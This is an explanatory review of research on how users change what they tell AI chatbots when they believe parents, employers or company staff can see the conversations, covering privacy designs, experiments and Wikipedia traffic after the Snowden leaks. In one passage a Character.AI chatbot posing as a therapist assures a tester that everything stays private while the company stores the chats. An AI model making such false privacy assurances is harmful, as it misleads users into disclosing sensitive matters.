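# How being monitored changes what users say to an AI system

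## Who can see a conversation with an AI system, and how users may respond

People use AI chatbots for homework and office work, and also to talk about illness, money, sex, family quarrels and other matters they may not have raised with anyone else. Many services store these conversations, and some let a third party see part of them. That third party may be a parent, a teacher, an employer, another person on the same account, or staff at the company that runs the service. Users who know or suspect this may say less, word things differently or go elsewhere, which affects how much the third party learns.

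Suppose a 15-year-old who has begun to hurt herself wants to ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about it, and she and her mother have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, her mother cannot read her conversations, but OpenAI may notify her mother if specially trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern. The notification briefly describes the type of concern but does not include the conversation. The girl can unlink the accounts at any time, but her mother then gets a notice. She may know all of this, or only that her mother "gets told things". She can ask her question anyway, pretend that it concerns a friend, borrow a classmate's phone, choose milder words or drop the subject. Her choice affects what her mother learns and how much help she gets.

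### Who may see what

An overseer here means a third party who can see some or all of a conversation between a user and an AI system. Products give overseers three kinds of view. Transcript designs show the full text. Summary designs show only topics or amounts of use. Alert designs show nothing until software or a human reviewer detects a danger, then send a warning.

Parents may encounter any of these three designs. They can read both sides of every conversation their child has had with Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot, according to Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?* Meta gives supervising parents a summary of up to ten topics from the past seven days, without the messages, according to its page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) says that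 a topic appears even when the chatbot declined to answer. Meta has since added alerts about suicide and self-harm, so one family can have two of the designs at once.

Schools and employers can often see more than parents can. If an organisation manages an account, its administrators may be able to read and export prompts, uploaded files, the chatbot's answers and the conversation history, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. How much they can see depends on the organisation's settings, the administrator's role and the law.

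The company that runs the AI system may also see conversations. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read consumer conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it needs to keep them for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the user's identity. It may also keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Deleting a chat therefore hides it from someone who picks up the user's phone, but not necessarily from a reviewer at the company.

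A sister who shares the user's account is a less obvious reader. People share chatbot subscriptions to save money, and those on the same account can often read one another's history. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of shared accounts in South Korea, argues that this history exposes more than a record of films watched or files changed. A chat log preserves the questions a person asked, their half-formed reasoning and the feelings they expressed.

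Logs can also reach readers whom users could not have foreseen when they wrote. Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, went bankrupt in October 2026. Under the deal described in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), chat histories would pass to the platform's new owner so that users can keep using their accounts. The deal excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, and it still needs a court's approval. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had opposed a sale of users' data.

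### Actual and perceived monitoring

Perceived monitoring is the user's belief that an overseer can see the conversation, whether or not anyone actually sees it. Only this belief can change what the user decides to type, while actual monitoring determines what reaches the overseer afterwards.

Users may think a conversation is more private than it is, or less. In a test by two American consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told the tester that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. The company was storing its users' conversations and later included them in its bankruptcy sale. A user who believed the chatbot would have spoken as if no one else could see the conversation. Conversely, a boy whose parents see only the word "Relationships" on a list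 may assume that they read every line, and be no more candid than if they did.

Some providers try to give users an accurate idea of who can see their conversations. Khan Academy tells every child who has access to Khanmigo that parents, and where applicable teachers and school administrators, can see the chats. Meta shows teenagers the same topic list that their parents get. But users who were told about monitoring at sign-up may not have it in mind later, for example when a child is upset at midnight. Perceived monitoring is also a matter of degree, which depends on who users think is looking, how much that person sees, how soon, and what he or she is likely to do about it. The 15-year-old may not mind a stranger at OpenAI reading her words but may mind very much that her mother might hear of them.

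### How users may respond

Song and colleagues use the term "observer effect" for changes in behaviour caused by the presence and gaze of others during everyday digital use. It covers several kinds of user response, which have different consequences for the overseer.

Concealment means staying on the monitored system but leaving things out, lying, or deleting the record afterwards. The girl conceals if she asks about trouble sleeping and never mentions the self-harm, or if she says the question is about a friend. Researchers who study what adolescents tell their parents make finer distinctions. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, list lying, keeping secrets, avoiding a subject and giving partial information, and note that lying by omission overlaps with keeping a secret. Deletion is common enough in shared settings that researchers study it in its own right.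 Song and colleagues cite interviews with women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh who routinely erased records from phones they shared with their families.

Displacement means taking the conversation to another account, product or person that the overseer cannot see. The classmate's phone is an example. Displacement can be open, and OpenAI itself advises people with a work account to use a personal one for anything they want to keep outside their organisation's administration. It can also benefit the user, as it may if the girl closes the chatbot and talks to the school nurse instead.

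Adjustment means still raising the subject but changing the tone, detail or framing to suit the overseer. Suppose the girl writes openly that she has hurt herself but cuts two angry paragraphs about her mother, because her mother might hear of them. An overseer would still learn about the self-harm, but the chatbot would answer without knowing about the quarrel that may have led to it. Adjustment is hard to separate from concealment because every change of detail leaves something out. A workable test is to count a change as adjustment if the overseer could still tell from the conversation what the user's concern was.

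Some users will carry on as before, because they have nothing to hide, trust the overseer, have forgotten about the monitoring or need the answer too badly to care. Others may perform for the observer. Song and colleagues mention earlier research on chatbots in public places, whose users joked or showed off when friends stood nearby. Similarly, an employee may pad out a work account with questions that look diligent. A teenager might write about self-harm so that a parent will hear of it, if an alert seems easier than a conversation. Users may also speak more freely in defiance, for instance by filling a chat with insults meant for the father who insisted on reading it.

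The term "chilling effect" comes from debates about law and surveillance. It refers to people refraining from lawful speech or searching because they fear the consequences of being watched. The term covers people's motive, whereas concealment and displacement describe only their behavior. If questions about self-harm fall by a fifth on a monitored service, some of the missing users may have been too frightened to ask at all and others may have asked somewhere else, but the service's own figures would not show how many did each.

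### How an overseer comes to know

Research on families offers terms for the overseer's side, many of which go back to Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*. Solicitation means that a parent asks the child, or the child's friends, what the child does. Control, in these studies, means only rules that require children to inform parents or get their permission, such as having to say where they are going before they leave the house. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall call these "monitoring rules", perhaps a clearer name. The "parental controls" in an app are mostly something else, since a setting that shuts off a chatbot at ten in the evening does not require the child to tell a parent anything. Voluntary disclosure means that a child tells parents things unprompted and by choice. Parental knowledge is what parents know about a child's life, whatever the source.

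These distinctions addressed a measurement problem. Researchers had defined monitoring as something parents do, but Tilton-Weaver and Marshall recount that most studies measured it by asking adolescents how much their parents knew. A high score could come from a parent who checked constantly or from a child who talked a lot. Later questionnaires measure parents' knowledge and its sources separately. Duke University's *Knowledge, Disclosure, Control and Solicitation*, for example, has 25 questions for adolescents, adapted from Stattin and Kerr's scale. Calling disclosure "voluntary" still requires some care, because adolescents sometimes tell their parents things only when asked or because they have no choice. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one item in the original disclosure measure dealt with willingness.

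How parents get information about a child affects what they know and how long they keep getting it. Suppose two mothers learn that their daughters self-harm. One hears it from her daughter and can ask what happened. The other gets an alert with a one-line description. The two might score the same on a questionnaire about parental knowledge, but the second mother depends on her daughter continuing to write candidly to a system that the daughter may now know alerts her mother. If the daughter stops, the alerts stop too, and the mother may mistake their absence for recovery.

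Through an alert, a parent learns something without asking the child (solicitation) or the child choosing to tell them (disclosure). The alert may lead to either. Monitoring can prompt solicitation, for example, when a parent uses one of Meta's suggested questions to bring up a topic they noticed on the list and ask what has been on the teenager's mind.

### What the monitoring is for

Whether a change in what users say counts as a success depends on the overseer's aim. One aim is to deter misuse, such as cheating on an essay or pasting a client's records into a chatbot. Another is to detect danger. For example, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes software that flags conversations suggesting a risk of suicide or self-harm. A person reviews the flagged conversations, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. A third aim is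 to support the user, either through the chatbot's own reply or through an adult who steps in. Meta's alerts also serve this aim, since they include expert advice on how to talk to the teenager.

A school could use the same software and on-screen notice to deter some messages and detect others, but making pupils hold back undermines detection, which depends on their candour. If the school wants fewer requests for ready-made essays and these disappear from its transcripts, it has succeeded, provided that pupils have not moved to their own accounts. If messages about self-harm disappear, the school has lost its warning, and some pupils may have lost the only place where they talked about it.

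Detection and support also do not always occur together. The girl who talks to the nurse instead of the chatbot gets support, but her mother's alert system detects nothing. If a girl keeps writing to the chatbot and triggers an alert, whether she gets support depends on how her mother responds. A user who adjusts by toning down her language may avoid triggering an alert and still get a useful answer from the chatbot.

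### What kinds of evidence can show

Evidence on these questions comes from experiments, behavioural records, and users' own reports. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to believe that someone is or is not watching, so they can attribute differences in what people say to that belief. But the sessions are usually short, and a stranger in a laboratory is a poor substitute for an observer the user knows, such as a parent. Behavioural records, such as search traffic and chat logs, capture people with real things at stake, often in very large numbers, but rarely show why someone stopped asking or where they went next. In surveys and interviews, users can explain their motives and disclose a second account that doesn't appear in the monitored system's logs. These reports depend on memory and on users' willingness to tell a researcher what they have been hiding from someone else.

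Long-term studies of parents and adolescents follow the same families for months or years. Their main advantage is that they can help separate a within-person effect, meaning a change in one person between times or conditions, from a difference between people. Suppose teenagers whose parents check on them a lot are more secretive than other teenagers. Researchers cannot tell from a single survey whether the checking caused the secrecy or the secrecy worried the parents into checking. Repeated surveys can show whether a given teenager tells their parents less after the parents begin to check more. Even then, something else, such as a new boyfriend or a bad term at school, may have caused both changes.

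## Experiments that change who the speaker thinks is listening

In the early 2010s, years before chatbots based on large language models became common, researchers at the University of Southern California kept a conversation the same and changed only who people believed was listening. They found that people were less guarded with a machine when they thought no human was behind it. Research on what people tell AI systems still tends to start from that result.

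### One interviewer, two stories about who runs it

In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and had each of them talk to an animated woman on a screen. She asked where they came from, then about symptoms, such as how easily they slept, and finished with happier subjects. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that artificial intelligence understood their speech and chose the replies. They told the others that the figure was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was picking its lines from a recorded set. They told both groups that they were anonymous, and each person was alone in the room.

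Regardless of what participants had been told, a hidden operator chose the lines in 57 of the 154 interviews that the team analysed, and software chose them in the other 97. Some people who thought they were alone with a machine therefore had a human listener, while others believed a colleague was running the conversation when there was no operator. This let the team separate the effect of perceived monitoring from that of actual monitoring.

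Only the belief affected how guarded people felt. On a questionnaire about fear of being judged, those who believed the interviewer was automatic averaged 16.5 points, and those who believed the colleague was operating it averaged 18.6. On a scale of flattering self-presentation, the averages were 56.3 and 59.8. Gratch and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.37 for self-presentation and 0.75 for fear. These are values of Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The 0.75 looks like an error, since the averages and the test result in the same paper give about 0.4. Both differences only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

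Participants filled in these forms after the interview, so the scores measure how they felt, not how much they said. One who believed the colleague was there remarked, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." A companion article by the same team, with Lucas as first author, examined disclosure. USC Today, the university's news service, reported the article's finding that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, later cited the article as evidence that these people also gave more personal details.

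The team dropped more than a third of its recruits, many of them because they were wrong when asked at the end who had controlled the interviewer. People who readily believe an unseen person is in control may differ from those who readily believe a machine is in control, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups were alike.

The study has a more serious limitation as evidence about overseers. The puppet story changed both who was talking to the participant and who was listening, because the colleague did both. But when a 15-year-old's mother may get an alert, the girl is still talking to a chatbot, and only her audience has grown. People might confide in a machine more easily than in a person and still hold back once someone else reads the conversation, or they might not hold back. Gratch and colleagues' design cannot distinguish these cases, and most later studies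 share the problem.

### A record that reaches the employer

In 2017, Lucas and colleagues studied a situation closer to being monitored by an employer. American service members returning from deployment fill in an official health questionnaire that goes into their military medical record. Many fear that admitting to mental health symptoms will cost them a posting or a security clearance. The researchers asked 29 members of the Colorado National Guard, just back from a year in Afghanistan, to answer the form's three questions about post-traumatic stress three times, on the official form, on an anonymised copy, and in conversation with the virtual interviewer. Before the conversation, they assured each person that nobody would watch it and that the recording would stay within the research team.

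The 24 people with complete data reported an average of 0.25 symptoms out of three on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymised copy and 0.79 to the interviewer. They reported significantly more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. Only the comparison between the two forms isolates the effect of the employer's record, and that difference was far from significant (p = 0.66, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about two times in three if the record made no difference). With 24 people, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Warner and colleagues (2011), whose work Lucas and colleagues discuss, had found two to four times as many symptoms on anonymous forms as on official ones. But only 1,712 of the 3,502 soldiers in that study volunteered to answer anonymously, and those who did may have had more to report.

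Something other than the record must then explain much of why people told the interviewer more. Lucas and colleagues credit rapport, since the interviewer followed up on answers and expressed sympathy. It also asked more open questions than the form, which allowed only yes or no. A second study, of 126 current and former service members, used the same wording in the interview and on the form. People reported 1.21 symptoms on average to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, a smaller gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap came from people who had scored low on a separate symptom checklist. They reported 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form, while people with higher scores reported about the same number on both. Everyone completed the anonymised form before the interview, so practice or reflection may account for part of the difference.

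### What language-model studies have found since

Students wrote shorter replies and felt less close to their partner when they believed it was an AI rather than a person, according to *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that a machine listener does not make people more open in general. In two randomised studies, 492 students at German universities spent 15 minutes exchanging written answers to questions with a partner they had never met. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, some by real students and some by PaLM 2, a Google model that is now several generations old. The researchers tested the effect of the label on 334 students who answered deeply personal questions, telling some that the partner was a person and others that it was an AI. When the researchers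 presented the model's answers as a person's, students felt closer to that partner than to partners whose answers came from real people.

Kleinert and colleagues read the shorter replies as a sign of lower motivation. That need not contradict the older finding, because a person can be unafraid of a machine and still put little effort into what they tell it. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of interviews led by a language model, describes how, without a human listener, some interviewees felt less social pressure while others saw less need to elaborate and gave shallower answers. An overseer therefore can't reliably tell from the length of a teenager's messages whether she is hiding anything.

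Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* They asked 373 people recruited online to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with them being asked whether they ever saw or heard things that others did not. The script was the same for everyone, but the other party was a doctor in the room, a doctor typing through a computer or a chatbot. People felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor typing and 3.85 for the chatbot.

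The gap between the chatbot and the doctor in the room was medium-sized (d = 0.59). The fairer comparison with the 2014 experiment is between the chatbot and the typing doctor, because neither was physically present. That gap was small and not significant (d = 0.22). Participants also seem to have doubted that the typing doctor was human. Their average agreement that they had chatted with a machine was 5.12 out of 7, not much below the 5.92 for the actual chatbot. They were also imagining a consultation and did not necessarily have symptoms of their own.

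The early finding that people tell machines more therefore does not always hold. It may hold when shame is the main obstacle to disclosure and the machine asks good questions, but fail when people distrust the machine or don't want to make the effort. None of these language-model studies included a third party who would read the conversation afterwards.

### Changing what happens to the record

Other experiments keep the conversation partner the same and change what happens to the user's words. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared a chatbot that introduced itself as a friendly stranger and promised to forget everything with one that introduced itself as a companion and promised to remember. Each of the 127 American participants had two short conversations with one of these chatbots, about a day apart.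 One conversation was about loneliness and lost relationships and the other was about books, sport, music and cooking, in random order.

Across both conversations, the promise to forget made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt. But when the chatbot asked about loneliness at the first meeting, people felt more comfortable with the one that would forget, rating their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for the one that would remember, a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. If they had talked about hobbies the day before, the gap disappeared, and they enjoyed talking about loneliness more with the chatbot that remembered them. Several said the easy first conversation had helped them open up.

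What people typed changed less, if at all. Answers averaged 84 words with the forgetful chatbot and 71 with the remembering one, but individuals varied so much that the difference could be chance. People's ratings of their own honesty were almost identical, at 6.6 and 6.5 out of 7. Scores that high leave little room for an effect, and someone who wasn't fully honest with a chatbot may not admit it right afterward. Some people who talked to the remembering chatbot said they held back. One kept answers about personal relationships vague, and another left out names and other identifying details.

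Memory was not the only difference between the chatbots. They also differed in their use of the words "stranger" and "companion" and in whether the second conversation displayed the first. Participants in both groups were also taking part in a research study. Cox and colleagues logged every message to both chatbots, including the one that promised to forget, but did not read them. The forgetful chatbot affected users' beliefs about the record more than the record itself, as do temporary chats, which OpenAI may keep for 30 days.

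In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI in job applications and interviews, a subject on which many had something to hide. One group submitted the transcript unedited. A second group could edit it freely before the researchers received it. A third group could also edit it, and software highlighted details that might identify the participant and offered to replace each one with a placeholder or a vaguer phrase. Both editing groups knew from the start that they could edit the transcript.

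With the highlighting, people removed 41.2% of their identifying details. Those who edited without help ended up with 2.6% more than they started with, because most of their edits corrected typos or changed nothing private, and some added new information. The researchers scored the answers for relevance, clarity and specificity, and found no significant difference in quality between the groups. A typical edit changed the name of a school district to "local school district". This is a mild adjustment, since a reader could still follow everything the person said about job interviews.

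The people with the most identifying details removed the smallest share of them. The quarter of people with the fewest details, about 3.5 each, removed 62% of them, while the quarter with the most, about 13 each, removed 36%. People in all the groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy, so feeling in control did not indicate that someone had protected their information.

A small study by Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, offers similar evidence. Ten computer science students did everyday tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising documents, in a ChatGPT imitation. In the first session, they focused on the tasks and showed little concern about the personal details in the material. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing a name, address or similar detail,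 and they began to remove or disguise these details, sometimes including ones the panel had not flagged. The sessions always came in this order and most of the details belonged to invented people, so the study can only suggest an explanation. Users who learned about monitoring at sign-up may not act on it until something reminds them as they press "send".

### Six weeks of reminders in Switzerland

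The most thorough experiment on chilling effects so far concerns online life in general, not chatbots. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) studied what they call dataveillance, the automatic and continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave online. Over six weeks in autumn 2023, they sent 19 prompts to a representative panel of German-speaking Swiss internet users aged 16 and over, and analysed responses from the 827 people who completed at least 12.

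Each prompt began with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each prompt was randomized separately, with a 70% chance that both the notification and the article mentioned surveillance. Otherwise, neither did. For example, one ordinary article reported a new abortion ban in American states. The surveillance version reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps for fear that the data could be used in connection with the ban. Participants believed the study was about news consumption.

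Participants were then given three requests on the same topic. They rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on it online. They said whether they felt comfortable searching for information about it and, if so, pasted in a link they had found. On topics where it was ethical to ask, they also answered a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, or chose the reply that they did not feel comfortable answering online.

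| Outcome | Effect of a surveillance prompt on the same person (95% confidence interval) | Comfort of people who got more surveillance prompts than others |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion, rated 1 to 5 | 0.17 points lower (0.13 to 0.21) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Searching for information, yes or no | Odds ratio 0.87 (0.79 to 0.95) | Lower (p = 0.03) |
| Disclosing personal information, yes or no | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.64 to 0.93) | No significant difference (p = 0.39) |

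An odds ratio below 1 means that people were less likely to feel comfortable. If 50 people in 100 would feel comfortable searching after an ordinary article, a ratio of 0.87 implies that about 47 would after a surveillance article. If 90 in 100 would feel comfortable answering a personal question, a ratio of 0.77 lowers that to about 87. Festic and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small, but the estimates are precise enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

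The middle column of the table shows within-person effects. Festic and colleagues compared each person's answers after surveillance prompts with the same person's answers after ordinary ones. Unlike in the long-term family studies, they chose the version at random each time, so a bad week at work could not systematically coincide with the surveillance articles.

The right-hand column shows whether people who happened to get more surveillance prompts were less comfortable overall. The evidence is weak, and only searching shows a significant association. One reason is that the probability of a surveillance prompt was 70% for everyone, so most people received close to 13 and the study could hardly compare heavy exposure with light. For opinions, the best estimate is that someone who got only surveillance prompts would be 0.42 points less comfortable than someone who got none, but this is uncertain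 enough that the true difference could be zero. The experiment is good evidence of a reaction in the moment, but it doesn't show whether such reactions build up into a lasting habit of silence.

Over the weeks from the first prompt to the last, participants' comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points, even though they also felt more watched. Their willingness to answer personal questions fell over the same period. Women, older people and those with less education were less comfortable sharing opinions and searching from the start, but Festic and colleagues found no consistent sign that the surveillance prompts affected these groups more than others.

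It is less clear that feeling watched produced the effect. The researchers measured that feeling with statements such as "My every move is watched online", and the surveillance prompts raised agreement by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Comfort with sharing opinions dropped four times as much. The statements about being watched may have been too general to detect a passing worry. But the surveillance articles also described harm that could come to people like the reader, and a frightening story may discourage people from discussing its subject even if they don't feel watched. Festic and colleagues also left out two of the 19 topics, online grooming and household electricity, because the surveillance versions had not made people feel more watched.

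The team later showed 33 participants their own results in focus groups, and most recognised themselves in them. Some said they held back more in daily life than in the study, because they trusted the university. Festic and colleagues conclude that they probably underestimated chilling effects, especially because everyone in the study already lived with constant data collection and the articles only added a reminder. That is plausible, though it relies on what people remembered about their habits half a year later.

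The study is indirect evidence about conversations with AI systems. Its participants read about surveillance by companies and states in general, and nobody told them that a particular person would see their answers. The study mostly measured how comfortable participants said they were, although pasting a link and declining a question are closer to behaviour. A father who reads his son's chats is a more definite threat than a data broker, so he may have a larger effect. The son also knows which subjects his father minds, and may hold back only on those.

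### Null results and opposite reactions

Other experiments found mixed results on how easily a reminder of surveillance silences people. According to summaries by Festic and colleagues, Stoycheff (2023) showed 540 Americans a website with either a cookie notice, which signalled surveillance, or a notice about content moderation, which signalled censorship. Both provoked negative feelings, but only the cookie notice led to chilling effects. Strycharz and Segijn (2024) ran an online experiment on digital advertising with 536 people in the United States and the Netherlands. How strongly people held back depended on how the advertiser collected data, and chilling effects were more common among the Americans.

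Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) found no such effect. They taught some of their 500 participants, mostly female students in Austria, facts about data collection and taught others how to protect their privacy. Neither lesson significantly changed what the students did, and those who learned the facts reported fewer chilling effects over time. The study compared separate groups, so it could have missed a drop as small as the one in Switzerland. But the results may also differ because plain information about who collects what inhibits people less than a story about someone coming to harm. If so, a school could calmly explain which conversations a teacher can see without frightening its pupils into silence, though Stubenvoll and Binder's students were learning about companies, not their own teachers.

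A few people in the Swiss study instead became more comfortable after reading about surveillance. Festic and colleagues call this a "warming effect" and suggest that reactance causes it. The psychologist Brehm proposed in 1966 that reactance motivates people to win back a freedom they feel is under threat. White and Zimbardo drew on this idea in 1975 in one of the first discussions of chilling effects. They also offered a competing account of the more usual response, in which surveillance makes people feel singled out, so they censor themselves to avoid notice.

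It is uncertain how rare the opposite reaction is. Festic and colleagues estimate that individual effects on opinion sharing ranged from a drop of about 0.50 to a rise of about 0.17. If those effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, roughly one person in six would have become at least slightly more comfortable sharing opinions. Yet when the team used a simpler calculation to look for people who had shown no chilling effect, hoping to form a focus group, it found none. The experiment also didn't measure defiance, so reactance is only a reasonable guess at the cause. If that guess is right, the average effect of monitoring hides a minority who speak up because someone is watching, and an overseer who hears more from them could mistake defiance for candour.

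### What no experiment has randomised

No published experiment appears to have told a random subset of people using an AI system for their own purposes that a parent, teacher or employer would read the conversation. In the 2014 experiment, the colleague in the next room was a stranger with no power over the participants. The service members' official form did reach an employer, but it was not a conversation with an AI system, and all of them filled it in rather than a randomly chosen group.

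No one has randomly assigned families or schools to transcript, summary and alert designs either, although companies already offer all three. It is therefore unknown whether children say more when they know their parents see only topics than when they know their parents can read every line. Nearly all the participants in these studies were adults, and most sessions lasted minutes. Even the six-week Swiss study did not check whether people who avoided a question in one place asked it in another, so this displacement has hardly been measured. No researcher has checked what a parent or manager would have learned from the conversations.

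Ethics explains part of the gap. A researcher could not promise a distressed teenager privacy while her mother read the conversation, or switch off suicide alerts for one group to measure the effect. Records of behavior after surveillance became public knowledge, such as search traffic after the 2013 revelations, avoid these problems but lack random assignment. A trial could still vary forms of monitoring that a school already plans to introduce. It might randomly assign classes so that some teachers see full transcripts and others see only topics, tell the pupils plainly what their teacher can see, and ask them in confidence at the end of term what they had used another account to discuss.

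## Search traffic and chat logs: what people did when they knew of monitoring

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described how the agency collected internet communications and obtained data from large internet companies under a programme called PRISM. The news gave many people a reason to wonder who could see what they looked up. Wikipedia and Google had long recorded their traffic, so researchers could compare what people did before and after the news without asking them.

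### The drop in Wikipedia views

In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) studied 48 English Wikipedia articles, including those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose articles whose titles matched the terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Readers opened these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so they did not consider the typical topic especially dangerous.

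Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19%. That comparison cannot distinguish a sudden drop in June from a slow decline that was already under way. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

Views = β0 + β1 × T + β2 × A + β3 × S + error

T is the number of the month, from 1 to 32. A is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. S is 0 before June 2013 and then counts the months, starting at 1. β0 is the starting level, β1 is the monthly growth before the leaks, β2 is the sudden jump or drop in June 2013, and β3 is the change in monthly growth afterwards. In effect, the method extends the earlier trend past June 2013 to estimate what would have happened without the leaks, and measures how far the real figures depart from it.

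For all 48 articles, Penney estimated an immediate drop of 995,085 views, about a third of May's total, with no significant change in growth afterwards. But the article on Hamas distorted the series, because fighting in Gaza drew 928,533 views to it in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, compared with an average of 71,912 in the other months. Without that article, the immediate drop was 693,617 views, or 24%, and views went from growing by 41,421 a month to falling by 26,092 a month.

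The sudden drop therefore appears whether or not the Hamas article is included, but the lasting decline appears only when it is left out. Leaving it out is reasonable, since a war explains its spikes. The size of the long-term effect still depends heavily on the assumption that readership would have kept growing. The equation implies a shortfall of about 1.5 million views a month by May 2014, more than twice the immediate drop, but part of that is growth that might never have happened.

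Penney ran the same analysis on articles that he did not expect to worry anyone, and on Wikipedia as a whole.

| Articles | Immediate drop in June 2013, as a share of May's views | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive terrorism articles | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security, such as "Department of Homeland Security" | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" | 2% | No |
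| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

The terrorism and domestic security articles differ less than the last column suggests, because a 19% drop that could be due to chance may still be real. The difference was clearer after Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, with drops of 25% for terrorism and 7% for domestic security. He also subtracted the 15% drop across Wikipedia from the terrorism figure, which left about 10 percentage points that general traffic did not explain. That is a better estimate of the possible chilling effect than the 30% he reported for all 48 articles.

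Even the 10-point figure is uncertain. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) pointed out that Penney counted only desktop views of the articles, at a time when readers were moving to phones, while his figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms. A gradual move to phones could explain some of the long decline, but it doesn't explain a sudden drop in one month well.

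### Other explanations for the drop

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, later sued the NSA and submitted Penney's analysis as evidence that surveillance had harmed the foundation. The US Justice Department asked a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine the analysis. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he concluded that it was "deeply flawed". Penney answered him point by point.

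Salzberg argued that the leaks could not have started the articles' decline, because 35 of the 48 had their busiest month before May 2013. But an early peak doesn't rule out an effect, since an article could have peaked during a news event in 2012 and still lost readers abruptly in June 2013. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, argued that combining the articles reduces such noise, and that his hypothesis required a drop in June but not a peak in May.

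The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 is a more serious problem. It drew readers to articles such as "Jihad" and "Ammonium nitrate" shortly before the leaks, and the drop in traffic as the news faded could look like a chilling effect. Salzberg moved the break in Penney's equation to April and then to May, and found a statistically significant reversal each time.

In reply, Penney tested which month fitted best. He left out one month of data, fitted the equation to the other 31, predicted the missing month, and repeated this for every month. A break in June gave smaller errors than one in March, April or May in 46 of 48 comparisons, some of which excluded "Jihad" and "Ammonium nitrate". The comparisons reused many of the same articles and months, so they are not independent. For the 23 most sensitive articles, Penney's appendix gives a significant drop of 152,067 views for a break in May,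 against 224,931 for June. The evidence favours June, but fading interest in the bombing may still explain part of the fall.

Part of the drop may also be seasonal. Salzberg found that people viewed the articles less in summer, and six of the 15 months after the break were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before it. Penney saw no reason why people would read less about terrorism in summer, but students might. The data include only one June before the leaks, which is too few to show how many people normally view these articles in that month.

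Salzberg also objected that the keywords came from a 2011 list, which would go out of date as public attention moved on. It included al-Qaeda but not Islamic State, whose article later drew more than 600,000 views a month. Penney replied that picking topics by hand would have introduced its own bias, and that Salzberg had no evidence that interest in the listed topics had faded. An ageing list, like the move to phones, would be more likely to cause a slow decline than a sudden drop.

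It is unclear how long the drop lasted. Salzberg collected figures for July 2015 to November 2018 and found that in many months average views were about as high as their peak before the leaks. But these figures included views from phones, and Penney's did not. For the Hamas article alone, including phones added more than 100,000 views in May 2018. Penney's data end in August 2014, so neither of them had a consistent series long enough to settle the question.

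Penney has since written, in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, that the surveillance chilled tens of millions of people, maybe more. The Wikipedia data cannot support a number like that because they count page views rather than people, and one reader who lost interest could account for many missing views.

### Google searches and the move to DuckDuckGo

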